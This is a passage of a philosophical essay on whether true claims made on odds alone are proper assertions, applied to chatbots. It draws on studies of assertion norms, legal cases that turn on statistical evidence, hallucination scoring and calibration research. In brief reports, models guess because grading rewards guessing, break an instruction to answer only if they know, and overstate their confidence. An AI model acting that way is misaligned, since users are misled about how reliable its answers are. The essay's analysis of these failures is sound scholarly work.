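The word "should" has also complicated research on assertion outside lotteries. In *The Test of Truth* (2013), Turri described speakers who had good evidence for something false, and most participants said the speakers should not assert it. He took this to support a norm that requires truth, as the knowledge norm does. In *No Knowledge Required*, Reuter and Brössel (2019) challenged his conclusion with their own results, which favoured justified belief. Kneer (2021), in *Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan*, surveyed 1,091 people in those countries and also found that a claim could be appropriate without being known or even true if the speaker had good reasons to believe it. In *Should I Say That?*, Marsili and Wiegmann (2021) argued that the evidence for a truth requirement resulted from how experimenters had phrased the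 question.

In DeRose's example, a man reads in a faulty copy of a newspaper that the Knicks won, when in fact they lost. If asked whether he should tell a colleague that they won, someone who knows the real score could naturally answer no, because the colleague would be better off without the false information. If asked whether he may say it, given what he has read, many would answer yes. If asked whether he is to blame for saying it, they would surely answer no. Only the question about permission directly concerns a rule that he could follow, and an experimenter who asks what he "should" say can get an answer about what would turn out best.

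The same ambiguity that makes justified falsehoods look improper could make true lottery assertions look proper. If participants know that the ticket lost and take "Should she say that it lost?" as a question about the best outcome, they have a reason to answer yes, because the statement is true and the ticket holder can stop hoping. They have to consider the speaker's grounds if the question is whether she *may* say it on the odds alone. If the question is whether she is to blame, they might excuse her even if they think she broke a rule. Turri's participants did not know whether Janice's ticket had lost, so their answers probably mix her grounds with their own guess about the result.

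### Machines as speakers

None of these lottery and assertion experiments has a machine as the speaker. In a separate experiment, reported in *Can a Robot Lie?* (2021), Kneer found that people were about as willing to say that a robot had lied as to say that a human had. This suggests that ordinary people will apply standards of honest speech to machines, whatever philosophers conclude about whether machines can assert. But lying means saying what one believes to be false, and a chatbot that gives a base-rate answer need not be doing that. The experiment did not test sincere, true claims made on statistical grounds.

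Some of the other studies include machines as sources of evidence. Friedman and Turri described Luigi, who uses an electronic device to find out whether his land is "terragenic". One version of the device tests his soil, and another lists the likelihood for soil in the region. Both give a chance of 1 in 10 million, and Luigi correctly concludes that his soil is not terragenic. Of 113 participants, 48% of those who read about the soil test said that he knew this, against 27% of those who read about the regional list. (As printed, the stories place his land in Springville and the regional figure in Springfield. If participants read them that way, some may simply have thought that Luigi had the wrong town.)

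Turri, Friedman and Keefner reported a similar experiment in *Knowledge Central*, about a taxi that had destroyed a man's rose garden. In one version, a computer analysis of video footage showed that 80% of the cabs on the road were blue. In the other, it showed that the cab itself was 80% likely to be blue. People put the probability that a blue cab was responsible at about 80% in both versions, but they were less willing to say that the jurors knew this, or that they should rule against its owners, when the figure described all the cabs. So people distinguish evidence about a group from evidence about a case even when both come from a computer. In both experiments, however, people were told which kind of evidence they had, and a chatbot's flat answer usually doesn't include that information.

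People may also hold a source's error rate against it less than philosophers do. Turri describes experiments in which the vast majority of participants said that an agent knew something, even though they had learned that the agent was wrong 90% of the time and classed it as unreliable. If people judge chatbots the same way, which nobody has shown, they could still say that a model knew an answer it happened to get right, even after learning that it makes many mistakes.

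A direct test would not be hard to design. Participants would read the same true sentence, such as "She was not born on 3 March", from either a chatbot or a person. They would learn that the speaker had based it either on a record of the woman's birth or only on the number of days in a year. Separate groups would then say whether the speaker was permitted to state it flatly, whether it should have done so, and whether anyone was to blame. *Knowledge Central* gives a reason to ask also whether a listener should rely on the statement. In its five experiments, with 1,710 participants in all, knowledge did more than belief or certainty to make people think that someone should act.

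### How language models judge speakers

*Assertion and Belief* (October 2026) tested twelve language models on Moore's paradox: eleven open-weight models and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. The researchers selected 200 simple statements, such as "The side gate is closed", from candidates that a language model had generated. They made three sentences from each by adding "but that's okay", "but I don't believe that" or "but it isn't". They then attributed the sentences to a speaker called Robin and asked the models whether what she said made sense.

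Overall, the models accepted the harmless sentences most often, then the Moorean sentences, then the contradictions, the same order in which people rank them. The models also distinguished asserting a sentence from reading it aloud. When Robin was reading "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and then added that she didn't believe it, acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points for models that reasoned first and 40 for models that did not. Acceptance changed much less for sentences that should not have been affected.

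To find out which norm best fits the models' predictions of what speakers will say, the researchers described Robin's evidence and beliefs and had each model rate how likely she was to say various things. In the most telling case, her evidence shows that a claim is true but she believes it is false, as when someone has read the safety report on a glass walkway and still can't believe that it will hold her. She may say that the walkway is unsafe under a belief norm, but that it is safe under a justification norm. Nearly all the models rated her as more likely to say what she believed. Ratings from three of the four model families fitted the belief norm better overall, and those from the fourth fitted both norms equally well when it reasoned first.

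The models did not apply this norm consistently when they interpreted what Robin had said. Many did not predict that Robin would say "The walkway is safe, but I don't believe it is", but when given the sentence, they answered that someone in her position could have said it. These mismatches were more common when the models reasoned before answering. Some models mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning, so they may have been recalling what philosophers say about the paradox instead of working out what Robin could properly assert.

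A belief norm would allow Robin to say that a ticket lost if the odds had convinced her. The study does not show that models would judge this acceptable, because it did not include the knowledge norm among the candidates and its statements were about things like gates, which a speaker can go and check. The ratings also measure only how models judge Robin. A model could apply a belief norm to her and follow no norm in its own flat answers.

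## What is wrong with a true claim made on odds alone

Suppose the friend tells the ticket holder "It lost" before either of them has heard the result, and he throws the ticket away. The ticket did lose, so her remark did him no harm. Her remark still violates the knowledge norm if she did not know, but it is not obvious what he has to complain about.

### Norms, blame and harm

Someone can break a norm of assertion without doing harm, as the friend may have done. A newspaper reader who repeats a misprint in good faith may satisfy a justification norm even though he harms a colleague, who bets on the result and loses money.

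Blame doesn't always follow from either. If the friend sincerely thought such long odds settled the matter, most people would excuse her. If she wanted him to believe she had seen the result, they would blame her even though the ticket lost. Even if a chatbot is not a fit target for blame, people can blame a company that sells its model as a source of facts while knowing the model gives recalled answers and base-rate answers in the same confident tone.

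A true claim can also make a hearer too sure of it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a user thinks there is a 90% chance that the dentist Kowalczyk was born in Poland, because of his surname. A chatbot tells her flatly that he was. She assumes it has found a record of him, and treats its answer as nine times as likely if he was born in Poland as if he wasn't. Her odds rise from 9:1 to 81:1, or about 99%. But the chatbot relied only on the surname, so she should have stayed at 90%. Even if he was born in Poland, she has counted the surname twice and sees less reason to check.

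### Buses and prisoners

Courts also have to decide whether odds alone are enough to hold somebody liable. *Legal evidence and knowledge* (2023) discusses an influential 1902 ruling in which a judge of Maine's Supreme Judicial Court held that a plaintiff "must adduce evidence other than a majority of chances".

The standard example is a bus case like the one Wells gave his mock jurors. In the version in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher 2012), an eyewitness who is about 70% reliable in such matters identifies the bus as one of the Blue Bus Company's, and courts readily rely on her. If there is no eyewitness, but everyone agrees that the company owns about 70% of the buses in the area, courts will usually refuse to find it liable. Yet the risk of a mistake is the same, since about 30 of every 100 buses that the witness identifies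 as Blue Bus buses in similar conditions will belong to somebody else.

Courts may prefer an eyewitness to statistical evidence even when the statistics are more reliable. In *Lotteries and the Roads to Knowledge Failure*, Ochoa Echeverria (2024) observes that courts would not normally hold someone liable on a base rate of 0.9, but would on the word of an eyewitness whose reliability is roughly 0.7. Philosophers call such disputes "legal lottery cases". They follow the same pattern as the ticket and the newspaper, where people reject the claim that is more likely to be true.

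In a second example, 100 prisoners are exercising in a yard when 99 of them attack a guard. The other refuses to join in, and no evidence shows who he is. Jones was in the yard, so there is a 0.99 probability that he took part. Most writers on the subject think a court should not convict him on that basis. But if he did take part, the conviction would be correct, and he, like the ticket holder, would have trouble saying what was wrong with it.

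Real courts are less consistent than these examples suggest. In *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, Chiao (2023) points out that American judges accept statistics about consumers' beliefs in trademark disputes, and sometimes accept them in mass injury cases where proof for each victim would cost too much. Refusing statistics can also be controversial. In 1987 the US Supreme Court rejected statistical evidence of racial bias in Georgia's death sentences because it did not show that any official had discriminated against the prisoner who brought the case.

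### Whether courts should care about knowledge

Enoch and his co-authors explain the usual reaction in terms of sensitivity. If a red bus had caused the harm, the witness would probably not have said it was blue, and the court would not have blamed the Blue Bus Company. But the company's market share would have been the same whichever bus had caused it. They add that market share gives no normic support, since a mistake based on it needs no explanation, only the response "you win some, you lose some".

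Enoch and colleagues explain the reaction but deny that courts should act on it for its own sake. They ask readers to choose which of two criminal justice systems their children will live under. System A convicts only people whom the courts know to be guilty, or only on sensitive evidence. System B has less respectable grounds for its verdicts but convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing A would be "knowledge fetishism". They extend the point to the knowledge norm, which says that people may assert only what they know. Even if the norm is correct, they ask why the law should tolerate more mistakes so that courts can make proper assertions.

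In *Sensitivity, Safety, and the Law*, a later reply to a critic, Enoch and Spectre admit they can't prove that a system open to statistics is always more accurate. But they think anyone who gives knowledge weight in law should be willing to defend doing so even where it leads to more errors. That demand is fair, and it applies to chatbots too. If one chatbot answered only from information about the subject and was right 98% of the time, and another sometimes used base rates and was right 99% of the time on the same questions, a user who cared only about avoiding falsehoods would choose the second.

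Enoch and his co-authors still think courts should be wary of statistics, because relying on them affects how people behave. Suppose John is outside a stadium, deciding whether to buy a ticket or climb the fence. If 98% of the crowd have climbed in and courts convict on that figure alone, he will be convicted even if he pays. If most people have paid, he will escape conviction even if he climbs in. Either way, the law gives him almost no reason to buy a ticket. Evidence such as a video of the fence does give him a reason, because it depends on what he does.

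On this account, a court that correctly convicts John from the crowd figure need not do him an injustice. The damage comes from the policy of convicting on such figures, which weakens everyone's reason to obey the law. The amount of damage will vary. Chiao notes that many people know little about how courts treat evidence, and that people also obey the law because they think it is legitimate or think the conduct it forbids is wrong. Few prisoners, for example, refrain from attacking guards only because of the rules of evidence.

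The argument does not apply to all evidence that involves statistics. Enoch and his co-authors suggest that DNA evidence is usually sensitive, since if the suspect had not committed the crime, the police would probably not have found his DNA at the scene. The estimate of how rare a DNA profile is comes from population data, but the sample itself is a trace of the event. The reports behind a model's recalled answer are traces in much the same way.

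*Statistical Evidence* (2022) argues, more radically, that statistics should be enough on their own for a criminal conviction or a civil ruling. It observes that few philosophers or legal scholars claim that discounting statistics makes verdicts more accurate. Most appeal instead to policy, or to some merit in a belief other than its likelihood of being true.

### The possibility that someone is an exception

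Unlike Enoch and his co-authors, the philosopher Sarah Moss holds that legal proof requires knowledge, although in a civil case the court may need to know only that the defendant is *probably* liable. In her view, a market share of 70% does not by itself provide this knowledge, because a moral "rule of consideration" requires people to keep in mind that a person may be an exception to a statistical generalisation. A juror who ought to take that possibility seriously for this defendant, and can't rule it out, does not know even that he is probably liable.

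This account explains how a true finding could be objectionable. If the rule requires jurors to consider that Jones may be the one who refused, they break it by ignoring that possibility, whether or not he attacked the guard. But the account works only if the rule is correct. *Reconsidering the rule of consideration* (Smartt 2020) rejects Moss's theory of legal proof because the theory depends on this norm. Chiao adds that it is unclear whether a statistic about buses is about the driver, to whom jurors might owe consideration, or the vehicle, to which they surely owe none. The lottery raises the same difficulty, because nobody owes a ticket moral consideration, yet "It lost" still sounds wrong. Moss therefore has to explain the lottery another way or treat it as a different problem.

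### Chiao's defence of algorithms

Chiao asks whether any of these arguments gives courts a principled reason to avoid algorithms, however fair and transparent they become. He begins with the claim that there is always some reason to prefer accurate verdicts, even if other values sometimes outweigh it. He contrasts this with the intuition that showing something to be true of many people like you is very different from showing that it is true of you.

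His main reply to the argument from sensitivity is that one can judge a method by how well it tracks the truth over many cases, instead of by what would have happened in one case had the facts been different. Doctors judge a COVID test by the share of infected people it detects and the share of uninfected people it clears. Among the 100 prisoners, the rule "convict everyone who was in the yard" catches all 99 attackers but also convicts the one innocent man, so it does nothing to separate the guilty from the innocent. But if 9,900 other people in the town are also under suspicion, the same rule catches all 99 attackers and clears 9,900 of the 9,901 innocent people. Whether a statistic separates the guilty from the innocent therefore depends on whom the court suspected to begin with.

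This helps Jones less than it may seem. The chance that a convicted prisoner is innocent is 1 in 100 whether or not the court counts the townspeople, and Chiao accepts that clearing people who were never really suspects does not make a rule acceptable. Once suspicion has narrowed to the yard, Chiao's own measure supports the sceptic's claim that a prisoner's presence there gives the court no further information. His stronger point is that convicting all the prisoners produces one false conviction while acquitting them all frees 99 attackers, so the right choice depends partly on how bad each kind of mistake is.

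Chiao also answers Georgi Gardiner, who argues that a court wrongs an innocent defendant if it can say only "you win some, you lose some" after convicting him on statistics. Chiao replies that the conviction is wrong because the man is innocent, and that years in prison are no worse for him when the conviction rests on a reliable statistic than when it rests on a mistaken witness. If that is right, a guilty man convicted on statistics has even less to complain about.

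Chiao limits his conclusion to law and does not claim to have answered every objection. When he sets out the sceptic's case, he extends it to language models with the example of a model that completes "The first person to walk on the moon was" with "Neil Armstrong" because those words are likely to come next. But that answer is probably recalled, so an answer like "Poland" for the dentist would be a better example for the sceptic.

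### Claims about people and claims about things

The legal arguments concern verdicts, so applying them to a chatbot's remarks extends them. Suppose a visitor to a hospital asks a chatbot what Maria, whose name is on a staff list, does there. The model has no information about her and answers "She is a nurse" because most women on such lists are nurses. The answer is correct but insensitive, since the model would have said the same if she were a surgeon. If Moss's rule covers such beliefs, anyone who accepts the claim on that basis also fails to consider that Maria may be an exception. She could reasonably resent this even though the answer is correct, because her being a nurse had no effect on what the model said. Enoch and his co-authors are unsure whether a person may blame or resent someone on statistical evidence alone.

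The argument about incentives applies when a claim is about something people can control and someone else will act on the claim. In *Statistical evidence and algorithmic decision-making*, Holm (2023) discusses a bank that wants to lend only to people who will not default, and argues against relying only on purely statistical algorithmic predictions. If a chatbot tells a bank "She will default" because many people in her district do, she can't change that answer by paying her bills, as she could if the chatbot relied on her own repayment record. The bank's decision may be equally accurate in both cases, but only using her own record rewards her for being careful.

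Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, takes a related view of the right to be "treated as an individual". In her account, the police may use statistical prediction, but the right requires that people be able to foresee which characteristics will be used as predictors and act to avoid them. Few people can avoid their surname or birthplace. But her account is about sharing the burdens of law enforcement fairly, and a chatbot that correctly names the dentist's country of birth normally imposes no burden on him. The same inference would be more serious if an immigration officer used it to decide whom to question.

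These objections mostly disappear when a claim concerns a thing, which makes no choices and has no standing to object. Suppose a courier loses one parcel in 1,000, and a chatbot with no tracking information tells a customer "Your parcel isn't lost". Enoch and his co-authors accept that statistics can make it rational to act, for example by avoiding the sandwiches from a deli with a bad record, and the customer may reasonably plan on her parcel arriving. But even if the remark is true, she may think it is based on information about her own parcel and stop checking.

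### Whether users have to know that an output is correct

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that a machine-learning system is trustworthy only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. Trusting a language model, in his sense, means accepting its statements as true. He holds that people need knowledge before they can stop inquiring into a question and act on the answer, and that reliability alone does not provide that knowledge.

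Vandenburgh compares some classifier outputs to blaming the Blue Bus Company for an accident because of its market share. One of his examples is a Covid detector that partly uses an irrelevant feature of the X-ray, the space above the patient's shoulders, much as other classifiers relied on annotations in the margins. The detector may often be right, but it could easily have been wrong about a patient who stood differently. In another example, a disease affects 2% of patients, so a system that almost never reports it will be right about 98% of the time, even if its answers have little to do with who is ill.

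His condition would also make it hard to trust a chatbot that mixes recalled and base-rate answers. He says we should not trust a person who knows what he is talking about 90% of the time and invents facts the other 10%, or a person who assumes that people hold the jobs most common in their social group. A user who can't tell the chatbot's two kinds of answer apart faces a similar problem, so on this view a correct answer would not entitle her to stop looking into the question.

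The condition seems right for someone who wants to settle a question, but less so for someone who has to choose between imperfect tools. If Systems A and B were diagnostic tools, most patients would prefer the one that makes fewer dangerous mistakes to the one that more often gives its users knowledge. Vandenburgh could answer that patients would be right to use the safer system but wrong to believe each result without further inquiry. If so, a true base-rate claim can still be useful for deciding what to do, and its fault is that it encourages the hearer to treat the question as settled.

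### One claim made to a million people

A friend who talks about one ticket makes one claim, while a chatbot may make similar claims to a great many people. Suppose a model makes a flat claim to each of a million people about his or her own case, and each claim has a probability of 0.999. The expected number of falsehoods is

1,000,000 × (1 − 0.999) = 1,000.

If the cases are independent, the actual number of false claims will almost certainly be between 900 and 1,100, and the chance that every claim is true is less than 1 in 10^434. If the million people had all asked about the same fact, the expected number would still be 1,000, but either all of them would hear the truth or none would.

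The total is large only because the error rate is multiplied by so many people. A newspaper that gets one report in 1,000 wrong would also mislead about 1,000 people if a million each looked up a different result, yet its reports are not lottery assertions. The total also doesn't make any true claim worse, because the roughly 999,000 people who heard the truth are no worse off when others are misinformed.

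Scale does affect blame. The friend can reasonably expect to be right, but a company that publishes a million such claims can be practically certain that some are false, so it can't later plead that nobody could have foreseen the errors. But the newspaper's publisher can't plead that either, so this objection isn't specific to relying on odds.

The total also leaves out who receives the falsehoods. Suppose exactly 1,000 of the million people have a disease, and a model with no medical information about any of them tells each one "You don't have it". Suppose also that a blood test for the disease gives the wrong result to one in 1,000 ill people and one in 1,000 healthy people. The expected errors for each are as follows.

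| Source of the answer | Ill people told they are healthy | Healthy people told they are ill | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate alone | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Blood test | 1 | 999 | 1,000 |

The model and the blood test have the same error rate, but the model misleads every person who is ill. If the disease is fatal without treatment and a false alarm leads only to a second test, the blood test is much better. If the treatment is dangerous and doctors give it without checking, the model could do less harm.

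Nearly all the healthy people hear the same true sentence from both sources, but they learn more from the blood test. A negative test lowers a person's chance of being ill from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in a million, while the model's answer leaves it at 1 in 1,000. So someone who hears a true claim made on odds alone may lack information that an equally accurate source would have given her. This objection to the model's answer is not reflected in the error rate, and it does not depend on whether anyone needs knowledge.

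Half of the 1,998 people whose blood tests positive are healthy, so "You are ill" is a poor claim to make without qualification, even though it depends on the patient's own blood.

Enoch and his co-authors ask why anyone should care whether a mistake calls for an explanation. Repetition also gives a practical reason to care. When a blood test is wrong, the laboratory can look for a contaminated sample or a faulty machine, and fixing the fault may prevent later mistakes. When the model wrongly tells someone that she is healthy, there may be no fault to find, since she was one of the 1,000. That matters little to a person who will make the claim once, but a company that will answer another million people can expect to mislead every ill person among them too, unless its model gets information about the people it answers.

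## Whether hedging, abstaining or citing a ground repairs the claim

A company that can't give its model information about every user can still change what the model tells users. The model can decline to answer when its confidence is low, add a word such as "probably", or show the evidence for a claim. Whether any of these repairs a lottery assertion depends on what was wrong with it. A high enough confidence threshold is sufficient if the speaker only needed better odds, but not if she needed information about the particular ticket.

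### Answering only above a threshold

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong, so each time it broke an instruction close to the knowledge norm.

Kalai and colleagues think that models guess partly because of how developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or for "I don't know", so a guess may raise a model's score and can't lower it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a short web article on the same argument, gives the example of a model that doesn't know someone's birthday. If it guesses "September 10", it has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, but if it admits that it doesn't know, it gets nothing. Of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined,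 nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold *t*. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and an error would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The penalty is 1 point when *t* is 0.5 and 9 points when *t* is 0.9. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) If a model's answer has probability *p* of being correct, its average score for answering is

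*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

This is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*, so answering pays only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold.

A model that follows Kalai and colleagues' rule obeys a high-probability norm, though they are designing exams and do not discuss norms of assertion. The score does not depend on how the model reached its answer. With *t* at 0.9, the claim that a stranger was not born on 3 March earns an average of 364/365 − 9/365, or about 0.97 points. A lottery assertion can therefore earn nearly full marks. The table applies the formula to this claim and three others from earlier examples.

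| Claim | Probability | Score at *t* = 0.5 | Score at *t* = 0.9 | Score at *t* = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She was born on 3 March" (invented) | 0.0027 | −0.99 | −8.97 | −996 |
| "The treaty dates from 1648" (recalled) | 0.7 | 0.40 | −2.00 | −299 |
| "She was not born on 3 March" (odds alone) | 0.9973 | 0.99 | 0.97 | −1.74 |
| "Her passport number does not end in 482913" (odds alone) | 0.999999 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

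The scoring discourages the invented birthday, the fault it was meant to correct, at every threshold shown. At 0.9, it also discourages the answer about the treaty, even though that answer depends on texts about the treaty, while it rewards both claims that rest on odds alone. At 0.999, it rewards only one of those two claims.

The same gap appears in definitions of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues use the word for plausible falsehoods, so a true lottery assertion doesn't count. They also mention another common definition, which covers any output grounded in neither the training data nor the prompt. The claim about 3 March might be a hallucination under that definition even when it is true, although the training text arguably supports the odds.

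Their ideal is "behavioral calibration", meaning that for any confidence threshold, a model gives the most useful answer that meets it. If a user asks when a stranger was born, no date or season comes near a threshold of 0.9, so the model should say that it doesn't know. But if the user asks whether the stranger was born on 3 March, a flat "no" is the most useful answer above the threshold.

A test could instead discourage base-rate answers through its choice of questions. Suppose half of the people called Kowalczyk in a test were born outside Poland. A model that always answered "Poland" would average 0.5 − 0.5 × 9, or −4 points, at a threshold of 0.9. Training on such tests would encourage the model to say "I don't know" about the dentist. The model would then also withhold an answer that is right for most of the Kowalczyks its users ask about, which anyone who accepts a high-probability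 norm would count as a loss.

### What "probably" changes

"Your ticket probably lost" is about how likely a loss is, not whether it happened. The friend knows the size of the lottery, so she knows that the ticket probably lost, and the knowledge norm permits her to say so. Her belief is sensitive, since she would not think a loss so likely if there were only two tickets. It also has normic support, because if a loss were not probable, there would have to be some explanation, such as a misprint in the rules she read. Hill and Schechter think the hedge helps Mary because it reminds her of the small chance of winning before she sells her ticket for a penny. Mandelkern and Dorst would often permit the claim even without the hedge.

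All this treats "probably" as part of what the friend asserts. It could instead signal that she is not fully asserting that the ticket lost. The result is the same, because then she has not made a flat assertion.

Claims about people are the main exception. Moss's rule of consideration can forbid "probably" as well, so if it covers the hospital visitor's question, "Maria is probably a nurse" has the same fault as "Maria is a nurse". Jülich objects to hedges in serious matters for a different reason. If a chatbot tells citizens that a cabinet secretary was "likely" corrupt, they may still take this as a verdict on the secretary, and Jülich doesn't think the hedge excuses the lack of grounds.

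A hedge also leaves out where the probability comes from. The user in the earlier example already thinks there is a 90% chance that the dentist was born in Poland, because of his surname. A chatbot relying on the same surname tells her that he was "probably" born there. She takes this as weak evidence from another source, three times as likely if he was born in Poland as if he wasn't, so her odds rise from 9:1 to 27:1, or about 96%. She has still counted the surname twice, though her error is smaller than it would be after a flat claim.

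A model also can't solve the problem by hedging everything. "The capital of Australia is probably Canberra" makes a well-supported answer sound like a guess, and if every answer contains "probably", users can't tell from the word which ones need checking.

### Whether models' hedges match their evidence

A hedge is useful only if the model uses it in the right places. Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025), in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, tested eight open-weight models on the difference between "may" and "must". In one story, someone has hidden a toy in a red, a green or a blue box. If the toy isn't in the red or the green box, it must be in the blue one. If the story rules out only the red box, the toy may be in the blue one, and a model that chooses "must" claims too much.

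The larger models chose correctly 80% to 95% of the time, and the smaller ones 51% to 72%. The best model, Qwen2.5-72B, got both versions of a story right for 91% of pairs. Qwen2-7B did so for only 2%, although it got 51% of the individual questions right, so it must have chosen the same kind of word for both versions of nearly every story. Models in all four families did better when "must" was correct than when "may" was, so they typically erred by overstating the evidence, which is also the mistake in a lottery assertion.

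These were 2024 models, and the large gap between small and large ones suggests that newer systems may do well on the boxes. But the stories contain all the evidence the model needs, whereas a user's question about the dentist requires it to estimate how much information its weights hold. Choosing the right word for a given amount of evidence doesn't show that it can make that estimate. Li and colleagues cite research by Yona and others in which models trained to follow instructions conveyed their own uncertainty poorly, and a finding by Sileo and Moens that models interpreted words for probability poorly. Sileo and Moens also found that further training on people's judgements of those words helped.

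Under the knowledge norm, a speaker should say "probably" only if they know that the claim is probable. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (Freedman and Toni, 2025) gives some reason to doubt that models meet this condition. Freedman and Toni collected 517 claims whose truth is uncertain, such as one about whether left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ, and wrote a negation of each. The probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to 1. When they asked GPT-4o directly for its confidence, the total was off by more than 10 percentage points for 59 of 100 claims, and by more than 15 points for 46.

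A narrower claim should also be less probable than the original, and GPT-4o gave it a lower probability 66% of the time. Freedman and Toni counted ties as failures, so a model that rounds its estimates to the nearest 5% would fail some cases for that reason alone. Rounding is a less likely explanation for the totals that were off by more than 15 points. Such errors affect threshold rules as well as hedges. If a model gave 0.6 to both a claim and its negation, both would clear a threshold of 0.5, and the model could tell one user "yes" and another "no" depending on how they phrased the question.

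A model may also be firmest about the facts it knows least well. *AssertBench* (2025) tested how models respond when a user presents a factual statement as right or wrong. Most models, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, stood their ground more often on facts they had misjudged when asked neutrally. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed the opposite pattern. The paper suggests that models take rigid positions to compensate for missing information, but the pattern alone doesn't establish this. The test also measured resistance to a user, which is different from leaving out "probably" in a first answer.

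Later training can make a model's confidence match its accuracy less closely. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The pretrained model was well calibrated, meaning that answers to which it gave a probability of, say, 0.8 were correct about 80% of the time. It was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards preferred responses.

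### Why good calibration would not be enough

Even if developers solved these problems and every model's stated confidence matched its accuracy perfectly, users could not tell a recalled answer from a base-rate answer that was equally likely to be correct.

Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 answers a probability of 0.95. Half are recalled answers and half are base-rate answers, and 475 of each are true. The model is perfectly calibrated, since 950 of its 1,000 answers are true. It would be just as well calibrated if all 1,000 had been recalled answers, or if none had, because calibration compares a stated probability with the share of claims that prove true, regardless of what each answer depended on.

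Kalai and colleagues refer to a standard for weather forecasters under which it should rain on X% of the days given an X% chance of rain. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning without looking outside meets the standard. They also point out that a model with no knowledge of the language could be calibrated by their own, weaker measure if it gave every possible text the same probability.

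Better information usually lets a forecaster give probabilities closer to 0% or 100%. A forecaster who studies the clouds can say 90% on some days and 5% on others, and will do better than the lazy forecaster at any task that depends on the weather. So calibration together with high confidence is good evidence that a model has learned something, though it may be only a strong base rate, as with the passport number.

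Kelly argues in *Statistical Structure Failure of Pointing* that this limit comes from how models store information. On Kelly's account, compressing the training text into a network's weights preserves recurring patterns, but not a recoverable link from an output to the evidence it came from. If Kelly is right, a model can't reliably point to the texts behind "Canberra", however accurate it becomes.

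Like a human memory, a model's answer can depend on reports about its subject even if nobody can trace it back to them. Kelly's argument therefore does not show that "Canberra" is a lottery assertion. It does cast doubt on the user's ability to find out from the model's own account whether the answer depended on such reports.

Checking that an answer is stable has similar limits. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) proposes four levels of tests, which check whether a model's recommendation changes when the question is repeated, reworded, narrowed with added details, or extended to related situations. If these tests were applied to factual claims, a guess based on a surname could easily pass the first two, since the surname stays the same. Added details may reveal more. If the question mentions that Kowalczyk grew up in Chicago, a model that is guessing should be less inclined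 to answer "Poland", whereas a model that had retained his birthplace from a biography would have no reason to change its answer.

### Certificates for serious claims

Anyone who thinks the speaker needs evidence about the particular case will want to see that evidence. Jülich proposes that in high-stakes matters a chatbot should assert or deny a claim only if it can produce a certificate, a record of its grounds that auditors can check and citizens can challenge. Otherwise it should answer "Undetermined".

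In his fictional example, a cabinet secretary has leased oil reserves on generous terms to a company whose executives may have paid him. The public standard for serious corruption requires, among other things, a payment worth at least $500,000 in exchange for the lease. At first the records show only that the payment was worth between $300,000 and $800,000, and nobody has established that it was in exchange for anything. The chatbot answers "Undetermined" and lists what is missing. Later a congressional committee finds that the secretary did trade the lease for the payment, and better records show it was worth between $760,000 and $840,000. The whole range is above the threshold, so the chatbot may say that his conduct meets the standard. A citizen who accepts that conclusion can still ask who set the threshold at $500,000 and why.

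A chatbot also needs a certificate to deny something. It cannot say that the secretary is innocent just because it lacks evidence of the payments. It must first rule out every lease and payment that could meet the standard. The same rule would improve the claim that a poet never won a national prize, because the chatbot would have to support it with a complete list of winners rather than the rarity of such prizes.

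"Undetermined" differs from an "I don't know" that depends on a confidence threshold, because a very high probability is not enough by itself to replace "undetermined" with a verdict. But Jülich allows a certificate to include a statistical guarantee if the declared rules specify a sound inference from the guarantee to the claim and ensure that the evidence applies to the case in hand. His proposal therefore doesn't automatically exclude every claim made on statistical grounds. An institution might declare that surnames are good evidence of birthplace, and anyone who objected would then have to challenge that rule.

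Checking a claim against a record before releasing it can repair the claim, even if the model began with a guess. Suppose a model drafts "Kowalczyk was born in Poland" because of his surname, and the system releases the sentence only if it finds a matching entry in a birth register. If the register had listed Chicago, the user would not have seen the claim. The released claim is therefore sensitive to Kowalczyk's birthplace, although the draft was not. A citation that the model adds afterwards has this effect only if the system would have withheld the claim without it.

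Jülich recognises that his requirement is stricter than Williamson's knowledge norm or Lackey's norm of reasonable belief, neither of which requires speakers to show their grounds. It would forbid many claims that those norms permit, including recalled answers for which the system can show no source. He defends the difference by pointing out that journalists and experts can usually be held to account afterwards, whereas a machine's verdict may reach the public with nobody clearly accountable for it. This defence is plausible for accusations of corruption, but it gives no reason to demand certificates for claims about national capitals, and he does not demand them there.

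Jülich contrasts his proposal with Wu's *From Capability to Assertability* (2026), which shifts attention from what a model can do to what it is entitled to claim. As Jülich describes it, Wu's account treats the admissibility of the evidence as one of several aspects of how a model presents a claim. Where the support is limited, Wu thinks the model should qualify the claim, and the people and institutions involved should set the governing standards. So Wu would let a chatbot give a suitably qualified answer in some cases where Jülich would require "Undetermined". Wu's approach gives people more of the information in the evidence, but it relies on models to hedge accurately and on readers to notice the hedge.

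### Costs, silence and bad citations

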